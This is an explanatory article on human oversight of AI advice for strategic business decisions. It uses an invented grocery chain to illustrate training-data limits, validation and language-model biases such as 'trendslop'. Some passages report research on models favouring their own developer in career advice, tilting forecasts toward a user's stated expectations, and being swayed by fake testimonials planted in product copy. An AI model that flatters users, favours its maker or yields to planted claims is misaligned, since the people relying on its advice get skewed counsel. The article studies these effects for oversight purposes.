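# Human oversight of AI advice in strategic decisions, and the limits set by training data and algorithm quality

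## Strategic decisions, AI advice and human oversight

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help them decide where to invest, what to buy and what to close. The systems forecast sales, rank sites or takeover targets, draft options for a board, and track a plan's progress. Human oversight means that people assigned to the task monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce harm from its use. Organisations usually promise it by saying that a person stays "in the loop", but this doesn't specify what the person can see, or what they can still change by the time they see it.

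### What makes a decision strategic

A strategic decision is a choice that commits large resources, is hard to reverse and has an uncertain outcome that may take years to appear. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), a brief from the research arm of a consultancy, uses a similar definition, and its examples include entering or leaving a market, major investments and mergers. Such choices are rare. Strategy execution is the period after the choice, when managers turn it into budgets and projects and make corrections.

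The board of a hypothetical grocery chain with 400 stores must decide whether to convert 40 of them to a discount format, with fewer products and lower prices. Converting a store costs $2 million, and converting it back would cost most of that again. The plan would cost $80 million in total. The chain has converted 12 stores before, all in the suburbs of large cities, but 24 of the 40 candidates are in small towns.

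The same invented chain also uses AI to order milk. The system forecasts the next day's sales in every store, and by the end of that day staff know how far off each forecast was. In a year they collect 146,000 forecasts paired with actual sales. If the forecasts are bad, the chain wastes some milk and fixes the system.

The conversion offers nothing like this. The board chooses once, and two or three years may pass before anyone knows whether the plan paid off. Early sales are a poor guide because shoppers come to look at anything new and competitors take time to respond. Results from the 40 stores count for far less than 40 independent tests, because the stores share one economy and one year of food prices. No one will ever see what the converted stores would have sold if the chain had left them alone. Analysts can compare them with unconverted stores, but management picked the 40 because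 they were different. Even a stated probability is hard to prove wrong, since a model that gives the plan a 70% chance of success may still have been right if the plan fails.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the essay that opens a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, builds a general argument on this difference. It holds that organisations hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance, whatever kind of reasoning the task seems to need. The essay names four conditions:

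- feedback is frequent and credible enough to score decisions;
- guardrails or a change of course can contain errors;
- someone can say what "good" means without inviting people to game the measure;
- someone can audit the system and answer for the result.

Milk ordering meets all of these conditions. The store conversion fails the first two and may not meet the third, because the board's goal could be profit, market share or keeping a rival out of town.

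Chief executives' reports fit the argument, though the figures come from a study by IBM, which sells AI systems. In the study, as reported by Business Today (2026), chief executives said that AI already makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention. Typical cases were pricing updates, inventory allocation and shipment rerouting, which are frequent and mostly easy to undo.

Whoever judges AI advice on a strategic decision cannot wait for the outcome to show whether the advice was good. They have to judge it by what went into it, which depends on the kind of model.

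### Two kinds of model, and what each contributes

Training data are the records or text from which a model learned its behaviour. The predictive models that businesses have used for decades learn from an organisation's own records. In the invented chain, analysts assemble six years of weekly sales, rents, local incomes and distances to rival shops, together with the results of the 12 earlier conversions. The software finds the combination of factors that best reproduces those results, then uses it to forecast sales for each of the 40 candidate stores and rank them. Suppose the average forecast is a 9% rise in sales.

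*Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises a study by Kumar and colleagues that tested machine learning on corporate acquisitions, using the stock market's reaction to measure success. The study found that models with extensive historical data can outperform human decision makers. The choice of measure matters because a share price moves within days of an announcement, while the acquisition may take years to prove wise or foolish.

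A language model learns from a large body of general text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. It can summarise a market report, draft three alternatives to a plan, argue against the preferred option or recall how other retailers fared with discount formats. Its only information about this chain is what staff provide, by pasting in documents or connecting it to the company's files. The model can read this material but has not been trained on it. In a study by Kanis and colleagues, also in the special issue, people who worked on a strategic problem with a language model considered more aspects of it but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve.

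Language models are the more common of the two. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and 41% of firms reported generating text with language models against about 30% that process data with machine learning. (Much of that text is presumably not advice at all.)

A recommendation is any AI output offered as a basis for choice, such as a forecast, a ranking, a drafted option or a proposed action. Both kinds of model can produce recommendations and, after the choice is made, help with monitoring by comparing results with the plan. AI agents are systems that can also carry out tasks through other software. In an example from Capgemini Research Institute, an operations chief's agent monitors factory performance across regions and recommends shifts in production.

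A single document often mixes the two. A language model may write the board paper around the predictive model's 9%, so the directors read one text with two separate sources of error. The 9% may be wrong because 12 suburban stores are a poor guide to small towns, and the paragraph beneath it may describe a rival's success that the language model invented. Checking for one of these errors, whether in the arithmetic or the references, will not uncover the other.

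How far to lean on either model also depends on the question. *Can AI Do Strategy?* sorts strategic questions into four levels:

1. What will happen if present trends continue?
2. What will happen if the firm takes a familiar action?
3. What would happen if it did something it has never done, but others have?
4. What new way of doing business would make a desired result possible?

The invented chain has already converted stores comparable to the 16 candidates outside small towns, so its question about them is roughly at the second level. For the 24 in small towns, the question is closer to the third. In the essay's division of labour, AI estimates effects at the second level, while people set the objective and weigh the trade-offs. At the third, AI can gather analogies, and people judge whether what worked elsewhere will carry over. The essay describes this as the position today and leaves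 open whether AI will need to reason about causes at all to do well at strategy.

### From data to execution

A recommendation passes through several hands before it has any effect. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution are different things, and they ask organisations to keep a record that runs from the source data through to the effects of the action and the new data those effects create. For the invented grocery chain the path looks like this:

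| Stage | What happens | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Analysts assemble store records and the results of 12 earlier conversions | Correct or drop records; halt the work if the records do not fit the decision |
| Model | The predictive model forecasts sales after conversion and ranks the 40 stores | Test the forecasts against past cases; refuse to use the model |
| Presentation | A language model drafts the board paper, with the forecast, the ranking and two alternatives | Check the claims; change what the directors see, and when |
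| Approval | The board accepts, changes or rejects the plan | Override the recommendation, in whole or for some stores |
| Execution | Managers convert the stores in four waves of ten while software compares sales with the forecast | Pause, alter or cancel the later waves |

Most promises about human involvement concern the approval stage, when other people have already settled a great deal. A director can reject the 9%, but can hardly object that every earlier conversion was suburban unless somebody included that fact in the paper. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even against the evidence. Intervening at the data stage takes a few days of an analyst's time, while waiting until after the first wave of conversions costs $20 million but provides real sales figures.

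The board's decisions also affect later forecasts, because sales in the converted stores become training data for the next forecast. The stores that the board turned down produce no such figures, so if the model wrongly ranked a good store last, nothing in the new data will correct the error.

### In the loop, on the loop, and human oversight

A human in the loop must approve each recommendation before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can step in. The invented chain could use both. The board would approve the conversions, and software would then move stock and advertising money between the new discount stores while a regional manager watched a dashboard.

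The two terms describe who has to act for something to happen, but not whether that person can recognise bad advice. A board therefore counts as "in the loop" even if it approves every plan in ten minutes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and its contributors include psychologists, computer scientists and a legal scholar. Its working definition of human oversight is a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor how the system operates and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has named and trained these people, so an executive who happens to notice a mistake is not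 exercising oversight. The work is often spread over several people and departments. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the paper distinguishes more and less demanding ways of achieving this.

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people and an AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and can change it. Overseers monitor the work, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor the result, repeating the cycle. Some handle single outputs as they appear. Others look for patterns over weeks and may have the model retrained, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. One person can hold several of these roles. In the invented chain, the finance director might use the store ranking to plan the budget and also be the reviewer, the person assigned to judge the recommendation and able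 to reject it. The director would then be checking advice that the budget already depends on.

The definition is somewhat hard to apply to strategy. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where similar cases recur and overseers can learn from them. A board that converts 40 stores once has no series of past cases to show whether harm is becoming rarer. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people hold the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm, and this does apply to strategy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly prompted their paper.

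### How widely executives use AI advice

Estimates of how much executives use AI vary widely between surveys. Yotzov and colleagues, working with central banks, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs. In the US and UK panels, at least, respondents take part unpaid and the organisers confirm their positions. Across the four countries surveyed, 28% of respondents did not use AI at all in a typical working week and 41% used it for up to an hour. The average was about 1.5 hours for all purposes, so strategic advice can account for only part of that time. Use appears heavier in large companies. Knowledge at Wharton describes a 2025 survey by the business school and GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy, of more than 800 senior leaders at firms with over 1,000 employees. About 82% used AI weekly and 46% daily.

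Surveys that ask directly about strategic decisions mostly come from companies with something to sell:

- Capgemini, which sells AI services, surveyed 500 top executives in August and September 2025. Of these, 17% said they actively use AI to support or inform strategic decisions, and 42% do so selectively. Only 1% expected AI to make certain strategic decisions on its own within three years.
- IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and 64% said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. Being comfortable with something is not the same as doing it.
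- Confluent, a technology firm, surveyed UK executives. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* reports that 62% use AI to make the majority of their decisions and that 46% rely on it more than on colleagues' advice. EconoTimes' *Confluent Director Says 62% of Executives Use AI in Decisions* (2026) describes Confluent as an IBM company, so its survey is not an independent check on IBM's.

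The Confluent figure is very hard to reconcile with 1.5 hours a week. The central banks' survey has a much better sample, but it is older, and use was rising fast. Average weekly use among its UK respondents rose by about half in less than a year.

Boards seem to be further behind. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies for the consultancy Deloitte, found that nearly half of the public ones had not formally enabled AI for board work. Boards that use AI do so mainly to summarise reports and prepare questions.

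Even light use of AI can influence decisions if executives defer to its advice. In August 2026 the research firm Charter polled 5,002 US workers. Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* (2026) reports that 32.8% of top executives said they trust AI over their own judgement in critical decisions, about twice the 16.3% of staff without managerial roles. Top executives also have the most authority to reject AI recommendations.

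Responsibility is often unclear as well. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. In it, 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear. *CAIOs see where AI creates value, but don’t decide investments* (IT-Online, 2026) covers an IBM survey of more than 1,600 heads of AI. Of these, 73% had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, but only 61% said that decision rights over AI were clear and consistently applied.

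## Checking whether the training data fits the decision

The saying that an output is only as good as the data behind it is a useful starting point for a board that cannot wait for the outcome. A theorem from information theory supports most of it, but a bad model can waste good data, and a few kinds of model give better answers than any single record they learned from.

### Why processing cannot add information

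Call the outcome $Y$, for instance whether a converted store makes a profit. Call the data $X$ and the recommendation $Z$. Mutual information, written $I(Y;X)$, measures how much someone's uncertainty about $Y$ shrinks when they learn $X$. It is zero when $X$ has no bearing on $Y$. If software computes $Z$ from $X$ and nothing else, then $Z$ has no link to $Y$ except through $X$, which mathematicians write as the chain $Y \to X \to Z$. Under that condition the data processing inequality holds:

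$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

The recommendation contains at most as much information about the outcome as the data did, and it contains that much only if the calculation discarded nothing relevant. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, puts it, "no amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data". Randomness doesn't get around the limit either. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that, for individual objects, a deterministic algorithm can raise the information one object holds about another by no more than a constant, and a randomised algorithm can do better only with negligible probability.

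Suppose, in an extreme version of the invented grocery chain's problem, that a conversion pays off only if no rival opens nearby within a year, and that the chain's records contain no information about rivals' plans. Then $I(Y;X)$ is zero, so $I(Y;Z)$ is zero too, and the ranking of the 40 stores is no more useful than a random order. A better algorithm would not help, but the chain might learn about rivals' plans by calling a commercial property agent.

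The phone call is consistent with the theorem because it adds to $X$. A director who remembers that a rival has bought land also adds to $X$, as does the general text a language model learned from before receiving the chain's files. A reviewer can therefore improve a recommendation by adding information that the data lack or by correcting a fault introduced in processing.

Inaccurate data can still be informative. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high contains as much information as a correct one, and anyone who knows of the fault can subtract five. Faulty business records are often similar. An analyst can partly correct for a fault they know about, but will otherwise pass it on to the board.

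### Training in suburbs, deciding about small towns

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions the training data describe and those in which people use the model. The invented chain faces one with its 24 small-town candidates, since its earlier conversions were all suburban. The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on how much damage such a shift can do. For a model $h$ that sorts stores into profitable and unprofitable, it reads

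$$e_{\text{use}}(h) \le e_{\text{train}}(h) + D + \lambda$$

Here $e_{\text{use}}$ is the share of stores the model gets wrong in the conditions where the chain wants to use it, and $e_{\text{train}}$ is the share it gets wrong in the conditions it learned from. $D$ is a distance between the two sets of conditions. $\lambda$ measures how badly the best single model would do if it had to fit both.

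The distance $D$ is defined by comparing models with each other. Suppose one simple model predicts a profit wherever many people live nearby, and another wherever incomes are modest. If they disagree about 5% of suburban stores but 30% of small-town stores, the gap is 25 percentage points. $D$ is the largest such gap for any pair of models that the software could have chosen. In this example, the suburban records offer almost no way to tell which model is right, because the two models nearly always agree there, but the choice between them matters a great deal in the towns.

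$\lambda$ is the smallest total error across both places that any one model of the chosen type can reach. It is small if the same rule works in both. If being near a rival helps a discount store in the suburbs but ruins it in a small town, a model that can't tell the two settings apart will fail in one of them, and $\lambda$ is large.

With an error of 10% in training conditions, a distance of 25 points and a $\lambda$ of 5 points, the bound on the model's error in the small towns is 40%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The model may well do much better than this, since the bound describes the worst case, but the suburban results are not enough to show that it will.

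The bound is useful because its terms require different evidence. Analysts can estimate the training error from past conversions. They can estimate $D$ before converting any stores, since it depends only on descriptions of the stores, such as population and income. But they cannot estimate $\lambda$ without results from small towns. Either somebody has to argue that shoppers there respond to low prices for the same reasons as suburban shoppers, or the chain has to test low prices there.

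### Coverage

The first check is whether the chain's own records include cases like the ones the board must decide. An analyst can do this with little mathematics by listing the range of each important characteristic among the 12 converted stores and marking every candidate that falls outside any of those ranges. In the invented chain, each converted store has at least 30,000 people within a ten-minute drive, while the 24 small-town candidates have between 4,000 and 11,000. The software will still produce forecasts for those 24 stores by extending a pattern beyond the range of its data, and these forecasts will look just like the ones for the other 16.

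The chain could restrict the recommendation to the 16 stores that its records cover. It could buy records from retailers that have converted small-town stores. Or it could convert two small-town stores first, for $4 million instead of $48 million for all 24. Two stores are a very small sample, and they would need time to settle, but they would give the chain its first direct evidence about $\lambda$.

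### Missing failures

Purchased records may leave out failures. Suppose a trade association sells the invented chain a file on store conversions at other retailers. Those retailers converted 100 stores, then closed the 40 that failed and deleted their records. Of the 60 conversions left in the file, 48 are profitable. A model trained on the file would learn a success rate of 80% (48 of 60), when the true rate is 48% (48 of 100).

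This error is large enough to reverse the decision. If a profitable conversion earns $1.5 million more than it costs and an unprofitable one loses the full $2 million, a success rate of 80% means an average gain of $800,000 per store. At 48% it means an average loss of $320,000. Over 40 stores, the board would expect to gain $32 million from a plan that on average loses $12.8 million.

Missing failures can distort a ranking as well as an average. Suppose half of the 100 conversions were in small towns, where most of the failures occurred:

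| | Small towns | Elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversions made | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Failed and deleted | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Left in the file | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Profitable | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Success rate in the file | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| True success rate | 36% | 60% | 48% |

A model trained on this file would rank small towns highest, although conversions there failed far more often. The usual test on records held back from training would not expose the problem, because those records come from the same 60 survivors. On them, the stated 80% probability would match the observed frequency, so the model would look well calibrated.

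Someone has to count the cases from a separate source. Capital budgets, leases and board minutes record conversions when a company starts them, before anyone knows how they will end. If the budgets show 100 conversions and the sales file shows 60, of which 48 made money, then 40 are missing. Without knowing what happened to those 40, an analyst can still say that the success rate is between 48%, if none of them made money, and 88%, if all of them did. To correct the ranking, the analyst must also find out where the missing stores were.

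### Proxy labels

A label is the result that a model learns to predict, and a proxy label is a measurable stand-in for the result that people care about. The study of acquisitions described earlier used the stock market's reaction as a proxy label. The invented chain's model predicts sales, with an average forecast of a 9% rise, but the board presumably cares more about profit.

A discount format lowers prices, so sales can rise while profit falls. Suppose a store has sales of $10 million and a gross margin of 25%, which leaves $2.5 million after paying for the goods. If conversion lifts sales to $10.9 million but cuts the margin to 21%, the store keeps about $2.29 million. Sales have risen by the full 9%, but the store has about $211,000 a year less to cover its other costs. Conversion pays only if the simpler format saves more than that in wages and waste, by enough to earn back the $2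 million. Some of the new sales may also have come from the chain's other stores a few miles away.

A model can predict its label almost perfectly and still rank the stores in the wrong order. To check for this, the analysts can take the few cases for which the chain knows both figures and see whether the stores with the largest sales gains also had the largest profit gains. If they did not, the analysts should change the label, even if that leaves them with fewer records.

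### Age and number of cases

Old records describe a market that may have gone. Suppose eight of the chain's 12 conversions opened before a rival discounter entered the region. Those eight drew shoppers away from full-price supermarkets, whereas a store that opens now must win them from another discounter. Analysts can fit the model to the older eight conversions and see how well it forecasts the newer four. They can also drop the older records and see whether the ranking changes. (Conditions can shift again after the board has chosen, which monitoring during execution has to catch.)

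For a language model, the relevant date is its knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training text ends. The model may have no information about a later price war. Its performance on earlier events can also overstate its ability, because its training text may include how they turned out. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, studied how the goals that people state affect a language model's output. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, telling the model what its output was for inflated its performance on periods before the cutoff. A company that tests a language model on its own well-publicised past decisions should expect similarly inflated results.

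Dropping old records makes the rest more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and the chain has few to begin with. Its file holds 124,800 weekly sales figures, from 400 stores over six years, but only 12 conversions and no comparable cases for the small towns. If 9 of the 12 conversions made a profit, the observed rate is 75%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 43% to 95%. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side would take some 72 independent conversions, and the chain's stores are not independent.

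With so few cases, it is also easy to fit a pattern that isn't there. A formula with a constant and eleven weighted store characteristics can generally reproduce any 12 results exactly, even random ones, so the board could not treat a perfect fit to the earlier conversions as evidence that the formula can predict new ones.

### What language models take from text

A company that buys access to a language model cannot inspect its training text, so none of these checks works directly. Researchers have to use the model's answers to infer what it learned.

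Language models seem to absorb a preference for familiar names from their training data. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asked models to recommend products and found that they favoured real brands over fictional ones with identical specifications. In 3,854 valid trials, the researchers added sales copy to the fictional brand's description. Claims that resembled evidence, such as user testimonials or an invented clinical trial, overcame the real brand's advantage 50–73% of the time. Appeals to scarcity and other overt sales pressure did so in only 9.6–12.9% of cases. For a board, this suggests that a well-known supplier or a much-discussed strategy may have an initial advantage, and that a false citation in the briefing papers could change the advice.

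The most direct test on strategy is by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, an article in *Harvard Business Review*. "Trendslop" is their word for advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's situation. They made models choose between two options in each of seven business tensions:

- exploring new markets or getting more out of the existing business;
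- centralising authority or decentralising it;
- short-term or long-term performance;
- competing with other firms or collaborating with them;
- radical or incremental innovation;
- differentiation, which means charging more for something distinctive, or commoditisation, which means winning on cost;
- automating work or augmenting the people who do it.

The seven models were ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GPT-5 (accessed through OpenAI's API), Gemini, Grok and Mistral. The researchers averaged each model's choices over 50 runs for each tension. On most tensions, nearly all the models leaned the same way. They overwhelmingly preferred differentiation to low cost, augmentation to automation, and the long term to the short term. The models showed real variation only on exploration versus exploitation.

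Romasanta and colleagues then tried to shift these preferences in ChatGPT-5 by varying the prompt in over 15,000 trials. They reversed the options, told the model that it was the manager, demanded pros and cons, and promised a reward. None of these changes moved the share of "biased" answers by as much as 2% on differentiation or augmentation. On the other five tensions, the answers moved by 22% on average, sometimes towards the favoured option and sometimes away from it. Most of this shift came from the order of the options, since reversing them made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

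In another set of over 15,000 trials, the researchers varied the context, from only naming the industry to describing the organisation in detail. The settings included banks, hospitals, non-profits and technology start-ups. Context shifted the share of biased answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. (*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026), a news report, gives a total of 15,000 simulations, about half the number in the article.) When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it frequently recommended pursuing both options at once, even where strategy scholars warn that the two require conflicting abilities.

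For the invented grocery chain, the preference for differentiation matters most, because a discount format is a low-cost strategy. A language model that drafts two alternatives to the plan may well make them look better than the plan, regardless of the figures for the 40 stores. Romasanta and colleagues suggest asking the model for the strongest case for the option it tends to neglect.

### A preference is not yet an error

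Nobody knows whether the unnamed company in the trendslop trials should have chosen differentiation, so the results show which way the models lean but not how often they are wrong. Romasanta and colleagues write that neutral models would cluster near the middle of the scale, but a good adviser might not. Suppose differentiation suits 70 firms in 100 and the adviser knows nothing else about the client. Recommending it every time would be right in 70% of cases, while recommending it at random 70% of the time would be right in only 58%. So even a unanimous answer to a general question may be sensible.

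The trials that varied the context are better evidence, since advice that hardly changes from one client to another is suspicious. But the advice should change only if the facts call for a different answer, and knowing that a client is a traditional construction firm does not settle whether it should compete on cost. Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco grew large through low costs, which shows that the neglected option can be right, but not that it was right in the trials. A better test would use cases where the facts determine the answer, such as a company with six weeks of cash choosing between this quarter's earnings and an investment that pays off in five years.

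The effect of option order also raises doubt about whether each preference is real, but a simple calculation can separate the preference from the order effect. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models take sides between the United States and China, put each question in two opposite wordings. The average of the two answers gives the model's actual lean, and half the difference gives the effect of the wording. Mistral agreed more readily than any other model with whatever statement it received, yet its average was neutral. Qwen reacted just as strongly to the wording but still leaned towards China. The same method works for option order. If a model chooses collaboration in 90% of runs when that option comes first and in 71% when it comes second, the average is 80.5%, so the model has a strong preference, and the order accounts for 9.5 points either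 way.

By this standard, ChatGPT's preferences for differentiation and augmentation look solid, since no change of prompt affected them much. The other five preferences are less certain. Order may also matter less when one option is plainly better. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked models to pick the better of two written answers, one of which was better by design. Language models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their choice when the answers swapped places. Those models are newer than the ones in the trendslop study, so the greater consistency could come from the models or the task. In the same experiments, models built to return probabilities instead of text did change their choices, mostly when they had already been unsure. That would be consistent with ChatGPT having no strong grounds for choosing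 between, say, radical and incremental innovation.

### Does the preference come from the training text?

Romasanta and colleagues argue that the models favor differentiation because the web contains far more praise of it than stories about efficient supply chains. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper in *Strategy Science*, similarly argues that the strengths and weaknesses of language models both come from their sensitivity to how often things occur in their training data. The explanation is plausible, but the trendslop trials did not test it, because they used finished models. These had gone through both pretraining, on general text, and post-training, in which developers use example answers and ratings of the model's replies. Either stage could lead a model to favor augmentation.

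Experiments that separate the two give mixed results. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, each on the other's instruction data as well as its own. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which favours the internet explanation. But the models were small, and anchoring differs from an opinion about strategy.

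A model's opinions seem to depend heavily on post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same pretrained models on two sets of example answers and tracked the positions they took on political questions. One set, drawn from real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points in one model. The other raised it by one point and made supportive answers more common. Later training on people's preferences changed these positions little. Bhatia and colleagues did not measure what pretraining contributed.

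A modest imbalance in the training examples may be enough to skew a model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built 11 sets of example answers to opinion surveys, in which the share matching one social group's majority view rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. When most examples matched one group's view, an even larger share of the trained models' answers did, on questions that the examples covered. This amplification largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still leaned towards the group with more examples. Perhaps reasoning would weaken trendslop too, but demanding pros and cons did not change ChatGPT's answers about differentiation.

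Differences between developers' models also suggest that web text is not the only influence on their advice, since the companies all train on much the same web. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested how models advised a research engineer on whether to take a job offer, varying whether the model's own developer was the current employer or the one making the offer. Anthropic's models substantially favoured Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Part of the bias came from which research papers the models cited, and part from how they interpreted the same paper.

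Trendslop has the opposite pattern, with models from different developers agreeing on six of the seven tensions. Training on the same web text would produce this agreement, and so would similar post-training, if people who rate answers everywhere like hearing about augmentation. Comparing models' answers to the seven questions before and after post-training would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a board gains less than it might expect from asking another language model for a second opinion, because the second model probably shares the first one's preference.

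*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reviews recent strategy tests in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to adapt them, respond to competitors and find a distinctive position. So models that keep recommending differentiation may not be very good at working out how a particular firm could be different. These tests scored the quality of the plans, though, and not how fashionable they were.

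### Where the saying fails

A model can be better than every record it learned from if the errors in the records are random. Suppose the invented chain's property director has scored 200 sites from 0 to 100. The scores follow a consistent rule based on five characteristics of the site, but mood and haste push each score up or down by about 10 points. A model fitted to all 200 scores recovers the rule and averages out most of the noise. With five weights to estimate, its typical error from that noise is about $10\sqrt{5/200}$, or 1.6 points. It then applies the director's rule more steadily than the director does. (Averaging a model's repeated answers relies on the same principle and belongs with testing.)

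This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the 200 scores together contain more information about the rule than any one of them. The model also doesn't correct the rule, so if the director has always underrated small towns, the model will consistently underrate them too.

Some systems learn from a simulator. DeepMind's AlphaZero became a stronger chess player than any human without studying human games. It started with only the rules and generated its own training data by playing against itself. In principle, the rules already determine the best move in every position, so in the sense of the inequality the games added no information. But no one can work out those moves from the rules in a reasonable time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) offers a way to describe this by measuring what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. By this measure, computation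 can create information, although it cannot by the classical measure.

Chess suits this method because the rules in the simulator are the real rules. A simulated grocery market also needs rules, such as how far people in a small town will drive to save $10 on their shopping. If the invented chain's analysts take that figure from the suburbs, the system will learn about suburban shoppers, even if it simulates a million conversions.

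## Testing the model before relying on its advice

Suppose the invented grocery chain's analysts have found the missing failures, replaced sales with profit as the label, and limited the ranking to the 16 candidates that resemble earlier conversions. A model trained on these records can still give bad advice, even while scoring well on a badly designed test.

### The objective

Training adjusts a model to predict a chosen outcome, the label, while keeping some measure of its mistakes, the objective, as small as possible. The objective determines how much each kind of mistake counts. Suppose a candidate store closely resembles five earlier conversions, four of which raised yearly profit by $300,000 while the fifth cut it by $1.7 million. A model that minimises the average size of its errors will forecast the middle result, a gain of $300,000, while one that minimises the average squared error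 will forecast the mean, a loss of $100,000.

Both forecasts are correct, but the gain is for a typical store and the loss is the average over many such stores. A board converting 40 of them needs to know the average. A director who sees only the forecast can't tell which objective produced it, so the board paper has to state the objective.

A language model's training does not measure the chain's profit. In post-training, developers reward replies that people rate highly, and people may rate a reply highly because it agrees with them. To test for this kind of agreement, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, cast Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini as pricing strategists and examined how far the models favoured information embedded in the user's prompt. The chain could run a similar check in an afternoon by asking for the same store's forecast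 twice with the same facts, mentioning once that the chief executive expects a 12% rise and once that she expects 3%. A gap between the two answers would suggest that her opinion influenced the forecast.

### Validation on later periods

To validate a model, analysts hold back some cases, train it on the rest and compare its forecasts for the held-back cases with what happened. Holding back cases at random is usually too easy a test when the records run over time. If the chain's analysts remove random weeks from six years of sales, the model learns from the weeks before and after each gap, but in real use it has to forecast from earlier weeks alone.

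A fairer test trains the model on the first four years and forecasts the fifth, then adds the fifth and forecasts the sixth. The test forecasts should also extend as far ahead as the decision requires. A model that predicts next week's sales to within 2% may be badly wrong two years out, and the board's $80 million decision depends on the longer forecast. Analysts should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as assuming that every converted store will match the average past conversion. If the model can't beat that rule on the later years, the chain has no reason to use it.

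A test also loses its value if analysts repeat it with different formulas until one passes. Suppose they try 20 formulas on the four newest conversions, using each only to predict whether a store made a profit. A formula no better than a coin toss has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. With 20 such formulas, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will do so. The analysts should choose a formula using older conversions and test it once on the newest ones.

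### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a test gives the model information that it won't have when the real decision comes. The chain's file might list how many checkout staff each store employs today. Stores that converted successfully have hired people since, so staff numbers appear to predict success. But the staff count at a store that hasn't converted yet can't reflect how the conversion will turn out. The analysts need to check when each field was recorded and delete any recorded after the decision.

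A language model's training text may already contain the answers to a test, as it would if the test used a company's well-publicised past decisions. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, ran into this problem with Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. They asked six models to explain the simulation and how to win it, and four gave detailed accounts that matched public teaching materials. So they renamed the company, its technologies and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. When they asked the six models about the simulation under its new name, four described a made-up simulation and two said they did not know it.

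This check covered only the new name. During play the models also received the figures and the course of events, which the renaming didn't change, so some recognition remains possible. Allen and McDonald argue that any remaining leak would raise scores generally but probably wouldn't change the differences between models. A company that disguises its own past decisions for a test can check for recognition by asking the model to identify the company in the case.

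The surest protection is to ask about events that have not happened yet, record the forecasts and wait.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the product launches to which a calibrated model gives an 80% chance, about 80% succeed. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of such forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

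Here $p_i$ is the stated probability for launch $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the launch succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better.

Suppose a model gives each of ten launches an 80% chance of success, and five succeed. Each success adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each failure adds $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, so the average is 0.34. Someone who claims no knowledge and says 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever happened, which is better than the model's score.

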